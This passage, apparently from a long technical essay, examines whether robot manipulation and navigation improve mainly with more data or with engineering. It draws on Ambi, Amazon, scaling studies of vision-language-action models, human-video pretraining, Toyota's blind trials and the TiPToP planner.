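The fleet size is the most reliable part of this calculation, since 1,000 robots record 1,000 times as much data as one. But the robots would have to work in many places on many tasks, and the post says this variety is very hard to get. If people teleoperated the robots, the fleet would also need at least 1,000 operators at a time.

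Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but he says software can't recover precise 3D finger and object movements from 2D images. A robot policy may not need an explicit 3D reconstruction to learn from human video, though. Physical Intelligence trained models on different amounts of robot data before adding human examples. Networks trained on little robot data represented the human and robot examples very differently, but the representations became much more similar with more data from more varied tasks. Human video may therefore become more useful as robot data grows, which would make Goldberg's ratio too pessimistic, but developers would still have to collect a good deal of robot data first.

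Simulation supplies exact robot commands but models contact inexactly. Goldberg therefore distrusts it for manipulation, although his own Dex-Net learned successfully from synthetic data. Simulation seems to work better when the policy depends less on the details of contact. Dex-Net had to learn where a grasp would hold, and random variation in friction and position led it to choose robust grasps. A robot that threads a cable has to respond to the contact forces themselves.

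Developers can also start with a network that has already learned from the web, as in vision-language-action models. The network then doesn't need robot data to learn what a shampoo bottle looks like or what "put it in the box" means. Comparing the amount of robot data with all the text used to train a language model leaves out this earlier training. But web pages contain very little about how hard to squeeze the bottle, so nobody yet knows how much of the data gap web training closes. Goldberg suspects that robots will need more data than language models because he considers their task more complex.

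### Collecting data from working robots

Goldberg proposes to address the data shortage by building robots that are good enough to sell and letting them collect data at work. To make them good enough, he would use what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that people can test and repair individually. The data then improves the robot and helps it learn related skills, so customers buy more robots, which collect more data. He argued for combining engineering with learning in this way around the time of the 2025 ICRA debate, and gives Waymo and Ambi Robotics as examples.

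Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, so he has an interest in its success. The company's AmbiSort machines use suction cups to pick up parcels and sort them for delivery. They run autonomously, but Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour and human operators then help. *PRIME-1*, a January 2025 company blog post by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, explains that Ambi first trained its robots in simulation, which let it start selling them without collecting much real data. By the time of the post, Ambi had deployed over 80 machines, which had recorded more than 200,000 hours of work.

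That is about 22 years of data, far more than the one year Goldberg used for his estimate. His estimate counted only teleoperation data, but the comparison again shows that hours alone are a bad guide. In the abstract for a talk at MIT's LIDS laboratory, he says Ambi's data closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

Ambi used some of the recordings to train PRIME-1. The network first learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's, which requires no human labels because each machine records both views. Engineers then trained it further to estimate depth from a pair of images and to predict whether a suction grasp would succeed. Compared with Ambi's previous best models for these tasks, its error was 19% lower on the first and 16% lower on the second. Both older models had been in production for months, so they were reasonable baselines.

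Error in the depth task kept falling as Ambi increased the training data by factors of ten, with no significant levelling off. Error also depended on the source of the data, rising by 23% when the engineers used public image collections instead of Ambi's own recordings for the first stage.

These results make a good case for collecting data from working robots, but they measure prediction errors rather than dropped parcels. Satish and colleagues give no figure for how much the machines improved. They write that they used about 10% of the data collected for these tasks, while a press release from Ambi Robotics puts the share at about 1% of all data collected to date. By either figure, computation and cost limited Ambi more than a shortage of recordings did.

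The cycle has sped up less than the argument might suggest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by February 2026 Ambi had logged over 250,000 production hours and 150 million packages. Taken at face value, this is an increase of only a quarter in just over a year. But Ambi has moved into a related skill, stacking parcels. In August 2026 it and Pickle Robot combined their machines into one system, in which Pickle's robots unload a trailer and Ambi's stack the contents (Evertiq, *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics*, 2026).

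### What large warehouses run in 2026

Amazon automated its warehouses mostly with robots that don't grasp items. After it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, low robots carried whole shelf units to workers, who still took out the items by hand. The Chinese business news site Huxiu (2026), drawing on an Ars Technica interview with Amazon's Scott Dresser, reports that Amazon now has over a million robots but only thousands of arms that pick up goods or parcels.

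One of these arms, Robin, lifts parcels from a pile. Engineers could write a rule for it, such as taking the largest or highest parcel first. Amazon instead trained a model on records of real picks to predict which pick was most likely to succeed. Success rose from 92.28% with the conventional strategy to 93.73%. That removes nearly a fifth of the failures, which matters because a warehouse handles so many parcels.

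Vulcan, an arm that works on shelves too high or low for people to reach comfortably, has the harder job of pushing other items aside in a crowded compartment without damaging them. Between January and March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. But it passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it couldn't find a workable plan. If the recorded attempts were the remaining requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests. Each failure can send a whole shelf unit on an extra trip to a human worker. Amazon still expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to expand Vulcan in 2027.

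Some systems are retired before they can benefit from their data. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, which coordinates several robot arms at one station. According to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay by February 2026 but kept the underlying technology.

Robots with narrower jobs already work at large scale. Stretch robots, which empty trailers and containers, now unload about 800,000 boxes a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Boxes have flat sides that suit suction, so Stretch avoids much of the variety that makes Vulcan's work difficult.

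### Engineering as a route to scale

In warehouses, engineering has so far been more a means of collecting data at scale than an alternative to it. Ambi's machines had to sort parcels reliably before any customer would let them record 200,000 hours of sorting, and Amazon could train Robin's model because robot arms already in operation had produced the records. Learning then improved particular parts of these systems. Goldberg says that Ambi still uses inverse kinematics and motion planning, and PRIME-1 provides no evidence on whether a single network could replace them.

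A fleet of this kind with 3,000 arms working 12 hours a day would also record 1,500 robot-years of data annually, but most of it would show the same arms moving similar goods in similar buildings. The blog post on robot data gives this as its reason for scepticism about industrial settings. Goldberg proposes expanding from each skill to a neighbouring one, but there are many steps between stacking parcels and clearing a kitchen table, and each may need new engineering before a robot is good enough to sell.

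Developers may also be able to reach the first sale with less engineering. Levine and colleagues proposed collecting data from deployed robots in 2016, and Levine now expects general-purpose robots to improve through their own work. Physical Intelligence has published an account by a company whose robots use vision-language-action models to pack online orders and already earn revenue. The company says conventional automation was too rigid for its variety of items and soft packaging, and that the learned approach improves with data instead of engineering hours. It gives no success rate with these claims, so its results are hard to compare with Ambi's. But if such robots can pay for themselves, engineering will be only one way to start collecting data at work.

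## Robot arms and humanoids trained on large datasets

Vision-language-action models, such as those that pack online orders, are the most direct attempt to apply the bitter lesson to robots. Their developers use the same kind of network for folding shirts and clearing tables, and expect to improve it mainly by adding data. Until recently, few groups had enough data to test this by varying the amount, but several have published measurements since late 2025.

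### From RT-1 to π0.5

In 2022, Google researchers trained a transformer called RT-1 on about 130,000 demonstrations recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. It picked one of 256 possible values for each part of a movement, much as a language model picks the next word. Its 2023 successor, RT-2, produced actions in the same way but started from a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. This let the robot follow instructions about objects that no demonstration had included, although it couldn't learn new movements from the web data.

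Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) also starts from a pretrained network, the backbone, but adds a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs a whole chunk of movement at once. This avoids picking values one at a time, which is slow, and rounding them, which is poorly suited to delicate work. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, an open model from the company Robbyant that follows this design closely. Its backbone processes images from three cameras and a written instruction. The action expert has its own weights, but in every layer it can use what the backbone has computed.

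The action expert is trained by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Training takes a recorded chunk of actions *A*, 50 timesteps long in LingBot-VLA, and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$A_s = sA + (1-s)\,\varepsilon$$

When *s* is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when *s* is 1 it is the recorded movement. The network *v*_θ receives the mixture, the value of *s* and the observation *O*. It learns to output the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, by minimising

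$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A_s, O, s) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

When the robot has to act, the program starts from fresh noise and follows these directions in small steps. For example, if the chunk is a single number, the right action is to move the gripper 10 cm, and the noise is −2, then the direction is 12. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, takes five steps of size 0.2, so the number would go from −2 to 0.4, 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 and finally 10.

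Like diffusion, this method works even when demonstrators passed the bowl on different sides. The first direction is roughly an average of the two routes, but the starting noise is usually a little closer to one of them, so the later directions lead towards it.

π0.5, from 2025, has much broader training data. As Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain, Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations from many kinds of robot with other exercises, such as answering questions about pictures and locating objects in them. The model also learned to name the next subtask. During a tidying job it might first output "pick up the spice bottle" and then generate movements with that phrase as its instruction. People had to label short sections of the demonstrations to make this possible.

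### What people still choose

These models are simple in the sense that nobody programs a grasp or a path, but their developers still make many decisions, often about how to represent movement. Xiaomi's team gave every gripper the same set of axes, so that "forward" means the same numbers on every robot, and expressed each target relative to the gripper's current position. They also removed stretches of post-training data in which nothing happened, and set the first-stage training mixture at one part pictures and text to nine parts recorded movement.

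Some decisions came from trial and error. Xiaomi's engineers improved results by training the backbone to predict the actions roughly, but results got worse when the action expert had access to that prediction. They suspected that the action expert was copying the prediction instead of using the images, so they blocked that access.

Robot hands require more design decisions than grippers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, trained on video of people's hands. It converted 21 tracked points on each hand into the 22 joint angles of a specific robot hand, using an optimiser that respects the robot's joint limits. A version that recorded only the wrist did badly on every task, and one that recorded fingertip positions was inconsistent.

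Not every addition helps much. Wu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA to match the output of a separate depth-estimating network, which gives it some built-in geometry. This raised the average success rate on real robots only from 16.2% to 16.9%, and the rate rose on two types of robot but fell on two others.

Most of these choices apply to every task, so they are more like convolution than the rule about the top and bottom of a mug. Recording demonstrations is the work that grows with the number of tasks. Wu and colleagues used 130 demonstrations per task on each robot, and Zheng and colleagues usually used 100.

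### Does success rise with data?

Training has at least two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large and varied dataset. In post-training, it learns from a smaller set of recordings that match the robot, and often the task, that the researchers will test. Scaling studies mostly vary only the first stage, so they measure how much pretraining data helps when the post-training data stays the same.

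Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes models trained on the largest dataset of any study in the table below, 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. At the other end of the range, *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 hours of human video and worked up to 50,000. It cites a still larger effort, Dyna-2, which used a million hours of human video and also found that robots did better at their tasks as the data grew.

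| Study | Pretraining data | Amounts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | Recording devices and robots | Parts of a 270,000-hour collection | Real-robot success rose |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Real-robot success rose from 53% to 75% |
| Wu and colleagues | Teleoperated robots | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Real-robot success rose on 25 tasks |
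| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Real-robot task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | Human video | 100 to 50,000 hours | Simulated success rose; on a real robot, 50,000 hours beat none |

The last column matters because many scaling curves show only prediction error, which measures how much the network's output differs from what a person did in recordings not used for training. *Motus2* (2026), for example, reports that prediction error falls steadily as the amount of video increases from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. That is encouraging, but as with driving, lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that the robot performs better.

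Generalist measured both. Its prediction error on a new task followed

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data and *D*_c and α are fitted constants. The formula has no floor, unlike the crossover model, so it implies that enough data would bring the error as close to zero as anyone likes. Measurements over a limited range can't establish that. Model size also mattered. Networks with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve.

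In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised Generalist's success rates when post-training used only 5.6 hours of recordings. The best results, which reached 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of post-training recordings, so general pretraining had not replaced task-specific data.

Generalist says it has since reduced that requirement. According to The Robot Report, the company claims that GEN-1, its 2026 model, averages a 99% success rate on tasks where earlier models achieved 64%, using one hour of robot data for each result. The company's data roughly doubled between those models, and Xiaomi's success rates rose far more slowly with data. If Generalist's figures are right, better training methods probably explain most of the improvement.

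### Xiaomi's curve

Xiaomi's results are the most useful for a forecast, because the company tested its robots in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects and published the success rates. The four tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without any pretraining on movement, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours.

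These numbers fit the crossover model surprisingly well when expressed as failure rates. The failure rate fell from 47% to 31% and then to 25%, which gives an exponent of about 0.3 and shows no sign of a floor. Halving it would take about ten times as much data. If the curve continued, robots would fail 10% of the time after about 400,000 hours of pretraining data and 1% of the time after about 800 million hours. Generalist already has enough recordings for the 10% rate, but nobody is close to 800 million hours.

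This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and rests on four tasks. It also holds everything else constant, which no company does. Xiaomi's final model used 100,000 hours, and post-training on a specific task can help a lot. After post-training on an average of less than 10 hours of recordings per task, the model succeeded in 75% of trials on four new tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times as many recordings, the averages rose to 85% and 53%, according to Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Success at refilling a printer dropped from 70% to 60%, but results from only ten trials per task are noisy.

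Larger models also succeeded more often. With 20,000 hours of data, the success rate was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Prediction error varied less across the three model sizes than across different amounts of data, and Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. On the real robots, though, going from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters removed more failures than going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data, so prediction error was a poor guide to which change would help more.

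### Rising curves and low scores

A robot can remain unreliable even while its performance keeps improving with more data. Wu and colleagues saw no levelling off at 20,000 hours of data, but on their full benchmark of 100 tasks, LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 16.9% of trials, even after training on demonstrations of every task. It was the best model in the comparison, with π0.5 at 13.0%. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA never completed dozens of the tasks, although it completed a few almost every time.

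Zheng and colleagues' scores also need careful interpretation, because they include partial credit. In their hardest task, a robot with human-like hands draws liquid into a syringe, squirts it into another tube and throws the syringe away. Picking up the syringe is worth 0.1 and pulling the plunger 0.2. An average of 0.71 over tasks like this one is impressive for such hands, but it doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

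They also fitted a formula for prediction error, *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*, and defined *D* as hours of video. This can't be right as printed, because the formula gives a negative value beyond about 3,000 hours and a squared error can't be negative. It would give sensible values if *D* were in thousands of hours. The fit is extremely close over the five amounts of video they tested, so the mistake is probably only in the units.

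### What ten times more data buys

Ma and colleagues, from several universities and NVIDIA, measured success directly, in a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks. They pretrained a network on human video, post-trained it on 50 robot demonstrations per task, and fitted

$$\text{success} = a + b\,\log_{10} H$$

where *H* is hours of human video. Every tenfold increase in *H* therefore adds *b* percentage points. In scenes like those in the demonstrations, *b* was 4.4. With new backgrounds and table surfaces it was 15.9, and when clutter, lighting and table height varied too, it was 10.2.

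With new backgrounds, the robot succeeded 25.2% of the time after training on 100 hours of video and 58.1% after 10,000. If each further tenfold increase in video added 15.9 points, success would reach 74% at 100,000 hours, 90% at a million and 106% at 10 million. Success can't exceed 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink, and the linear trend describes only the middle of the range.

Each further ten-point gain also requires about 4.3 times as much video in total. A team with 100 hours would need another 330, which a few people could record in a month, but a team with 10,000 hours would need another 33,000.

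A better design can improve success as much as a lot of extra data. In a second series, Ma and colleagues had the network generate a short video of what should happen next before choosing its actions, and expressed those actions in the camera's coordinates. With new backgrounds and 100 hours of video, the success rate was 49.1%, compared with 25.2% in the first series. At 5,000 hours, the advantage had shrunk from 24 percentage points to about 10. This matches Sutton's third premise, that a designed improvement matters most when data are scarce, though the new design still helped at the largest amount of data where the two series can be compared.

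Their smaller experiments include an even easier improvement, which takes only a few lines of code. With 1,000 hours of human video, randomly changing the colours and brightness of the robot's training images seems to have raised success in the fully varied scenes from about 29% to over 50%. In the second series, ten times more video added only about 8 points in those scenes. If that trend continued, matching the gain from changing the images would take something like a thousand times more video. The method works because it builds in people's knowledge that a cup is still the same cup in dim light, which is much easier than recording enough rooms for the network to learn this.

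Making the geometry consistent had a similar but smaller effect. The video came from several sources, which used different coordinate systems for the camera and wrist. When Ma and colleagues converted everything to one system, the success rate rose from 43.2% to 52.2% with new backgrounds and from 18.0% to 26.4% in the fully varied scenes. Based on the first series' curves, achieving the same gains by adding data would take four to seven times more video.

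### Learning from people's hands

Recording a person at work with a head-mounted camera doesn't require a robot, and the person can often do their normal job while being recorded. But the video contains no robot commands, and a human hand doesn't look or move like a gripper. Software has to estimate where the hands went, and someone has to decide which robot movement corresponds to each hand movement.

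Goldberg doubted that software could recover precise enough motion from ordinary video. Ma and colleagues' results partly address this doubt. About 41,000 of their 50,000 hours came from internet video with estimated wrist positions, after they discarded more than half of the original footage. But they reduced each hand to a position, an orientation and a degree of opening, so they avoided the finger movements that worried Goldberg most. Learning from the motion estimates improved performance with new backgrounds: a network that learned only to predict the video succeeded 13.0% of the time, while one that also learned hand motion for half of the footage reached 34.8%.

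In simulation, pretraining on 500 or more hours of human video gave better results than pretraining on the same amount of robot recordings, and 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. A likely reason is that human video is more varied, since people work in far more places than robots do.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues supports this. They built one series of datasets that covered more tasks and scenes as it grew, and another that covered the same 2,288 tasks at every size. Success rose more steeply in the first series, and they recommend increasing variety and hours together. However, both series end in the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the first rose more steeply mostly because its small, narrow datasets gave worse results. A hundred varied hours were more useful than a hundred repetitive ones, as Aude Billard would have predicted.

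A bigger dataset often comes with more training, so either could explain an improvement. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared five amounts of human video, from none to 7,831 hours, with the same number of training steps and the same robot data. Success on four real tasks rose with every increase in video, so extra training cannot explain the improvement in this system.

Physical Intelligence found that human video helped a model only if it had already been trained on varied enough robot data. Kareer and colleagues took versions of π0.5 that had seen different fractions of the company's robot data and gave each one a few hours of human video per task. The video showed something the robot recordings lacked, such as sorting eggs by colour. Models trained on none or a quarter of the variety in the robot data gained nothing from the video. Those trained on three quarters or more gained clearly,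 and adding recordings from other types of robot increased the gain.

For the full model, adding human video raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. Egg-sorting accuracy rose from 57%, barely better than chance, to 78%. More robot data couldn't have taught the sorting rule, because no robot recording contained it. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that without the human video, egg sorting stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data.

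Human video wasn't always as useful as robot recordings. For clearing a table, recordings from the robot itself gave a score of 65%, compared with 25% for human video alone. Human video helped about as much on this task as recordings from a different type of robot arm.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and Ma, whose models benefited from human video without any pretraining on robots. The amount of video and the engineering probably explain the difference. Kareer and colleagues had 14 hours of human video for their four main tasks and deliberately did little to make the human and robot data similar. The other two teams had thousands of hours and converted hand movements carefully. A large and varied collection of robot data may therefore be one way to make human video useful, but not the only one.

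On physical robots, human video helps most when the setting has changed. Ma and colleagues tested robots on four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, with and without training on 50,000 hours of human video. In the familiar setting, the video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5%. With a new tablecloth or different lighting, it raised success from 2.5% to 67.5%. Tasks without any demonstrations were much harder. Adding about 46,000 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 such tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%.

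Figure, which also trains its humanoids on human video, reported in September 2026 that Helix 2.5 had raised the success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. Engineered systems struggle in unfamiliar homes because nobody has modelled the furniture. But a robot that fails 44% of the time still needs a person nearby, who might be able to do the job faster without it.

### Objections

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks published an essay arguing that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video, because video doesn't record touch. People rely on touch when they do up a button or feel a screw catch its thread. Zheng and colleagues' robot is a partial counterexample, since it separated single cards from a tightly stacked deck and unscrewed bottle caps using cameras and joint positions. But it failed many times, and a lack of touch may explain some of the failures. Some developers seem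 to agree with Brooks that touch is missing, because they have begun to add it to models pretrained on human video.

Ma and colleagues note that other groups have found limited or inconsistent gains from human video, and their own experiments suggest why. In one version of the model, success with new backgrounds fell from 46% to about 33% when they added wrist cameras to the robot after pretraining on a single head camera. The added views hurt performance because the human video had nothing like them. Results that depend this much on the training setup are hard to turn into a general scaling law.

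Most of this evidence also comes from companies that stand to gain if customers and investors believe that more data will produce better robots. These include Generalist, Xiaomi, Physical Intelligence and Figure, as well as NVIDIA, which sells the chips for training them. The companies choose which tasks to report. Ma and colleagues have released their data, code and trained models, and Wu and colleagues have released their model and benchmark data, so other researchers can check those results more easily.

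### Toyota's blind trials

Small tests are unreliable even when nobody has a motive to exaggerate. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over ten trials will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and over 50 trials by about 7. The person running the trials can also unintentionally favour one model, for instance by placing a mug where it is slightly easier to grasp.

The Toyota Research Institute tried to remove these problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Its researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared it with networks trained from scratch on one task each. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each task and model. The order was random, and the people running the trials didn't know which model was in control. Before each trial, they lined up the objects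 with a transparent picture of the intended starting position. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the recorded trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

The results support pretraining, but less strongly than most company announcements suggest. After further training on each task, the pretrained model did better than the single-task networks on two of three fairly simple tasks from the pretraining data. Its success rate was clearly higher on only two of five difficult new tasks, such as coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, although it completed more of the steps on four. For setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task network did with all of them.

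Without further training on each task, the pretrained model did no better than the single-task networks on any of the real-world tasks, and sometimes did worse. The team later found a mistake in how they had scaled the training data, which may have contributed. They also report that, in simulation, extra training on turning a cup upside down produced a model that often didn't move at all.

The Toyota researchers varied the amount of pretraining data only in simulation, where more data helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce. Their real-world trials therefore show that pretraining is useful, but not how quickly its benefit grows with more data. They also acknowledge that their statistics don't account for chance differences between training runs, which can make the same recipe produce a better or worse network.

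### The missing comparison

Neither these scaling studies nor the Toyota trials tested an engineered system on the same tasks. Xiaomi compared its model with π0.5, Wu and colleagues with three other learned models, and Toyota with single-task networks. The results therefore don't show where the crossover point is, or whether learned policies have already passed it.

This is excusable, because nobody has a good engineered system for rolling up a T-shirt, and building one for each of Wu and colleagues' 100 tasks would take years. The learned model needed 130 demonstrations per task on each robot, which is much less work. For deformable objects and cluttered homes, learned policies may be ahead simply because there is no serious engineered alternative.

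That excuse doesn't apply to stacking bowls or putting a pen in a bin, which resemble the mug task. Average success on Wu and colleagues' benchmark was below 20%, so a well-built pipeline could plausibly win on many of the simpler tasks. In one of the few direct tests, TiPToP's developers compared their planning system with a vision-language-action model.

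## Planning systems built from learned parts

Like the mug pipeline, TiPToP searches for collision-free movements, but it gets its description of the scene from large pretrained networks. An older study compared a similar design with an end-to-end policy on the task of finding objects in unfamiliar homes. Its main result is out of date, but the study explains how a policy can do well in simulation and then fail on a robot.

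### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three systems on a wheeled robot in six homes. The robot had no map and received only the name of a target, such as a couch or a toilet. At each step it could drive 25 cm forward, turn 30 degrees or stop. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the target, within 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions.

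The classical system builds a floor map with 5 cm cells. It still uses a learned part, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, to label the objects in each camera image. It places these objects on the map using depth readings, and a conventional planner finds a path. The robot heads for the nearest unexplored area until the target appears on the map.

The modular learned system differs from the classical one only in how it explores. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated homes, uses the map and the target to pick the next place to look. It can learn, for example, that couches are rarely in kitchens. In one home, the robot reached a couch in 84 steps with this system, compared with 181 steps with the classical system, including a detour through the kitchen.

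The end-to-end policy takes images, depth readings, object labels and the robot's position, and outputs the next step directly, without a map. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator, and some versions were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

| System | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% of 60 attempts |
| Modular, with learned exploration | 81% | 90% of 60 attempts |
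| End-to-end, version chosen for the homes | 48% | 23% of 60 attempts |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10, in one home |

The paper's abstract reports that the end-to-end policy dropped from 77% to 23%, but those numbers come from different versions of the policy. Gervet and colleagues tried four versions in one real home and chose the one that did best there, which had done worst in simulation. That version fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in real homes. This is still a severe drop, especially since the other two systems did slightly better in real homes than in simulated ones. The modular system beat the classical one by only six attempts out of 60, which could be chance.

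The end-to-end policy failed mainly because simulated images don't look like real ones. An object-labelling network trained on simulated images had a precision score of 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end policy has to interpret a new image at every step, so its mistakes accumulate. The exploration network receives only a map, and a map showing a couch beside a wall looks much the same whether the couch is real or simulated.

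The map also let the modular system work with the robot's camera without retraining. The original end-to-end policy required a horizontal view of 79 degrees, but the camera covered 42, so the researchers had to retrain it. Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor, which sometimes closed off a doorway on the map or missed a wall because of a mirror.

### End-to-end navigation since 2022

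In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an end-to-end policy entirely in simulation that worked on real robots. Training used reinforcement learning in up to 150,000 simulated houses and took 4.5 days on 32 GPUs. The policy found its target in 15 of 18 attempts on the same model of robot that Gervet and colleagues had used, and in 12 of 15 on another.

A likely reason is that the policy gets its visual input from a vision network pretrained on real photographs. Zeng and colleagues kept this network's weights fixed during training, so it couldn't adapt to the quirks of simulated images. Gervet and colleagues had recommended a similar remedy, putting an abstraction between the images and the policy, but here the abstraction consists of learned features instead of a hand-designed map.

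More demonstrations alone had achieved little. SPOC, a similar policy that learned by imitating shortest paths, succeeded in 57% of simulated tasks after 100,000 demonstrations and in 60% after 2.3 million. PoliFormer reached 85.5% on the same benchmark and still appeared to be improving after about 700 million steps of practice. Zeng and colleagues suspect that shortest paths contain too few examples of recovering from mistakes. This explanation fits the theory of compounding errors and supports Sutton's preference for learning from experience over imitation.

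Adding a separate object detector to mark the target in the camera image helped SPOC, which learns by imitation, much more than extra demonstrations did. With the detector, SPOC succeeded on the real robot in 15 of 18 attempts, up from 9, and PoliFormer succeeded in 16, up from 15.

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) report 17 of 18 for another policy, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They trained their own policy in simulation with a million randomly generated robot bodies. It averaged 78.9% on three real robots, one of them with two camera arrangements, none of which had appeared in training. The policy in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) transferred less well, succeeding 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors, in ten trials.

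So the 23% success rate for end-to-end navigation is out of date. The later studies don't clearly show whether it has caught up with the modular system's 90%, because they used other buildings and didn't test the modular system for comparison. Their samples are also small. Fifteen successes in 18 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 59% and 96%.

Newer systems use fewer sensors and hand-built maps, but they still combine several components. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI that follows written directions using one ordinary camera. The model learned from 2.4 million simulated trips and succeeded in 77.4% of trials on a simulated benchmark, against 72.1% for the best rival with depth sensors or several cameras. It only picks the next waypoint, usually by pointing to it in the image. On a robot, a small network turns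 the waypoint into a path and a conventional controller drives the motors. In the benchmark, a conventional path-finder did that work.

### How TiPToP carries out an instruction

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot arms built at MIT and tested there and at the University of Pennsylvania. In the paper's example, the instruction is "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, several other snacks and a can of Sprite that blocks one of the packets.

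The arm moves to a fixed pose and takes a pair of pictures with a stereo camera on its wrist. A pretrained network compares the two pictures and estimates the depth of every pixel. The software turns each pixel into a 3D point and converts its position from the camera's coordinates to the robot's:

$$\mathbf{p}^{\text{world}} = T^{\text{world}}_{\text{hand}}\; T^{\text{hand}}_{\text{camera}}\; \mathbf{p}^{\text{camera}}$$

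The joint angles give the position of the hand, *T*^world_hand. The position of the camera on the hand, *T*^hand_camera, comes from calibration. Even a small error in the camera's calibrated angle can make the gripper miss.

A second network proposes grasps for everything in the resulting cloud of points. Meanwhile Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's vision-language model for robots, draws a box around each relevant object and translates the instruction into a formal goal:

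$$\text{On}(\text{crackers}_1, \text{tray}_1) \wedge \text{On}(\text{crackers}_2, \text{tray}_2)$$

This step uses knowledge that would be very tedious to program, such as which of several orange packets contains peanut butter crackers. Another network traces the exact outline of each object. The software then wraps the object's points in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The hull is quick to compute, but it fills in the inside curve of a banana.

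The system now has objects, grasps and a goal, and needs a sequence of movements. This is the job of task and motion planning. The planner first lists possible plan skeletons, which are sequences of steps with the physical details left blank. A simplified one is

$$\text{Move}(q_0, q_1, \tau_1),\;\; \text{Pick}(\text{crackers}, g, q_1),\;\; \text{Carry}(q_1, q_2, \tau_2),\;\; \text{Place}(\text{crackers}, p, q_2)$$

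Only the arm's starting position *q*_0 is known. The planner has to find the grasp *g*, the placement *p*, the joint angles *q*_1 and *q*_2, and the paths τ_1 and τ_2. It has to choose them together, because a grasp that is fine for lifting a packet may make the gripper hit the edge of the tray when it puts the packet down. Pipelines that settle on a grasp before looking for a path are prone to this problem.

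For each skeleton, the planner chooses grasps, placements and joint angles at random, using a graphics card to do thousands of calculations at once. Most of these candidates are impossible at first. An optimiser then adjusts the placements and joint angles of all the candidates together until some avoid collisions, leave the objects stable and stay within the arm's reach. If enough succeed, a motion planner computes the paths. Otherwise, the planner tries another skeleton.

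In the example, every skeleton that goes straight to the blocked packet fails because the can obstructs all the grasps. The planner succeeds with a longer skeleton that moves the can first. The search found this plan by combining general descriptions of picking and placing that people had written, including what must be true before each action and what it changes, without a specific rule about moving cans.

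Finally, the arm follows the planned path to within about 5 mm. Execution is open-loop, so the system does not use the cameras once the arm starts to move.

### Trials against a vision-language-action model

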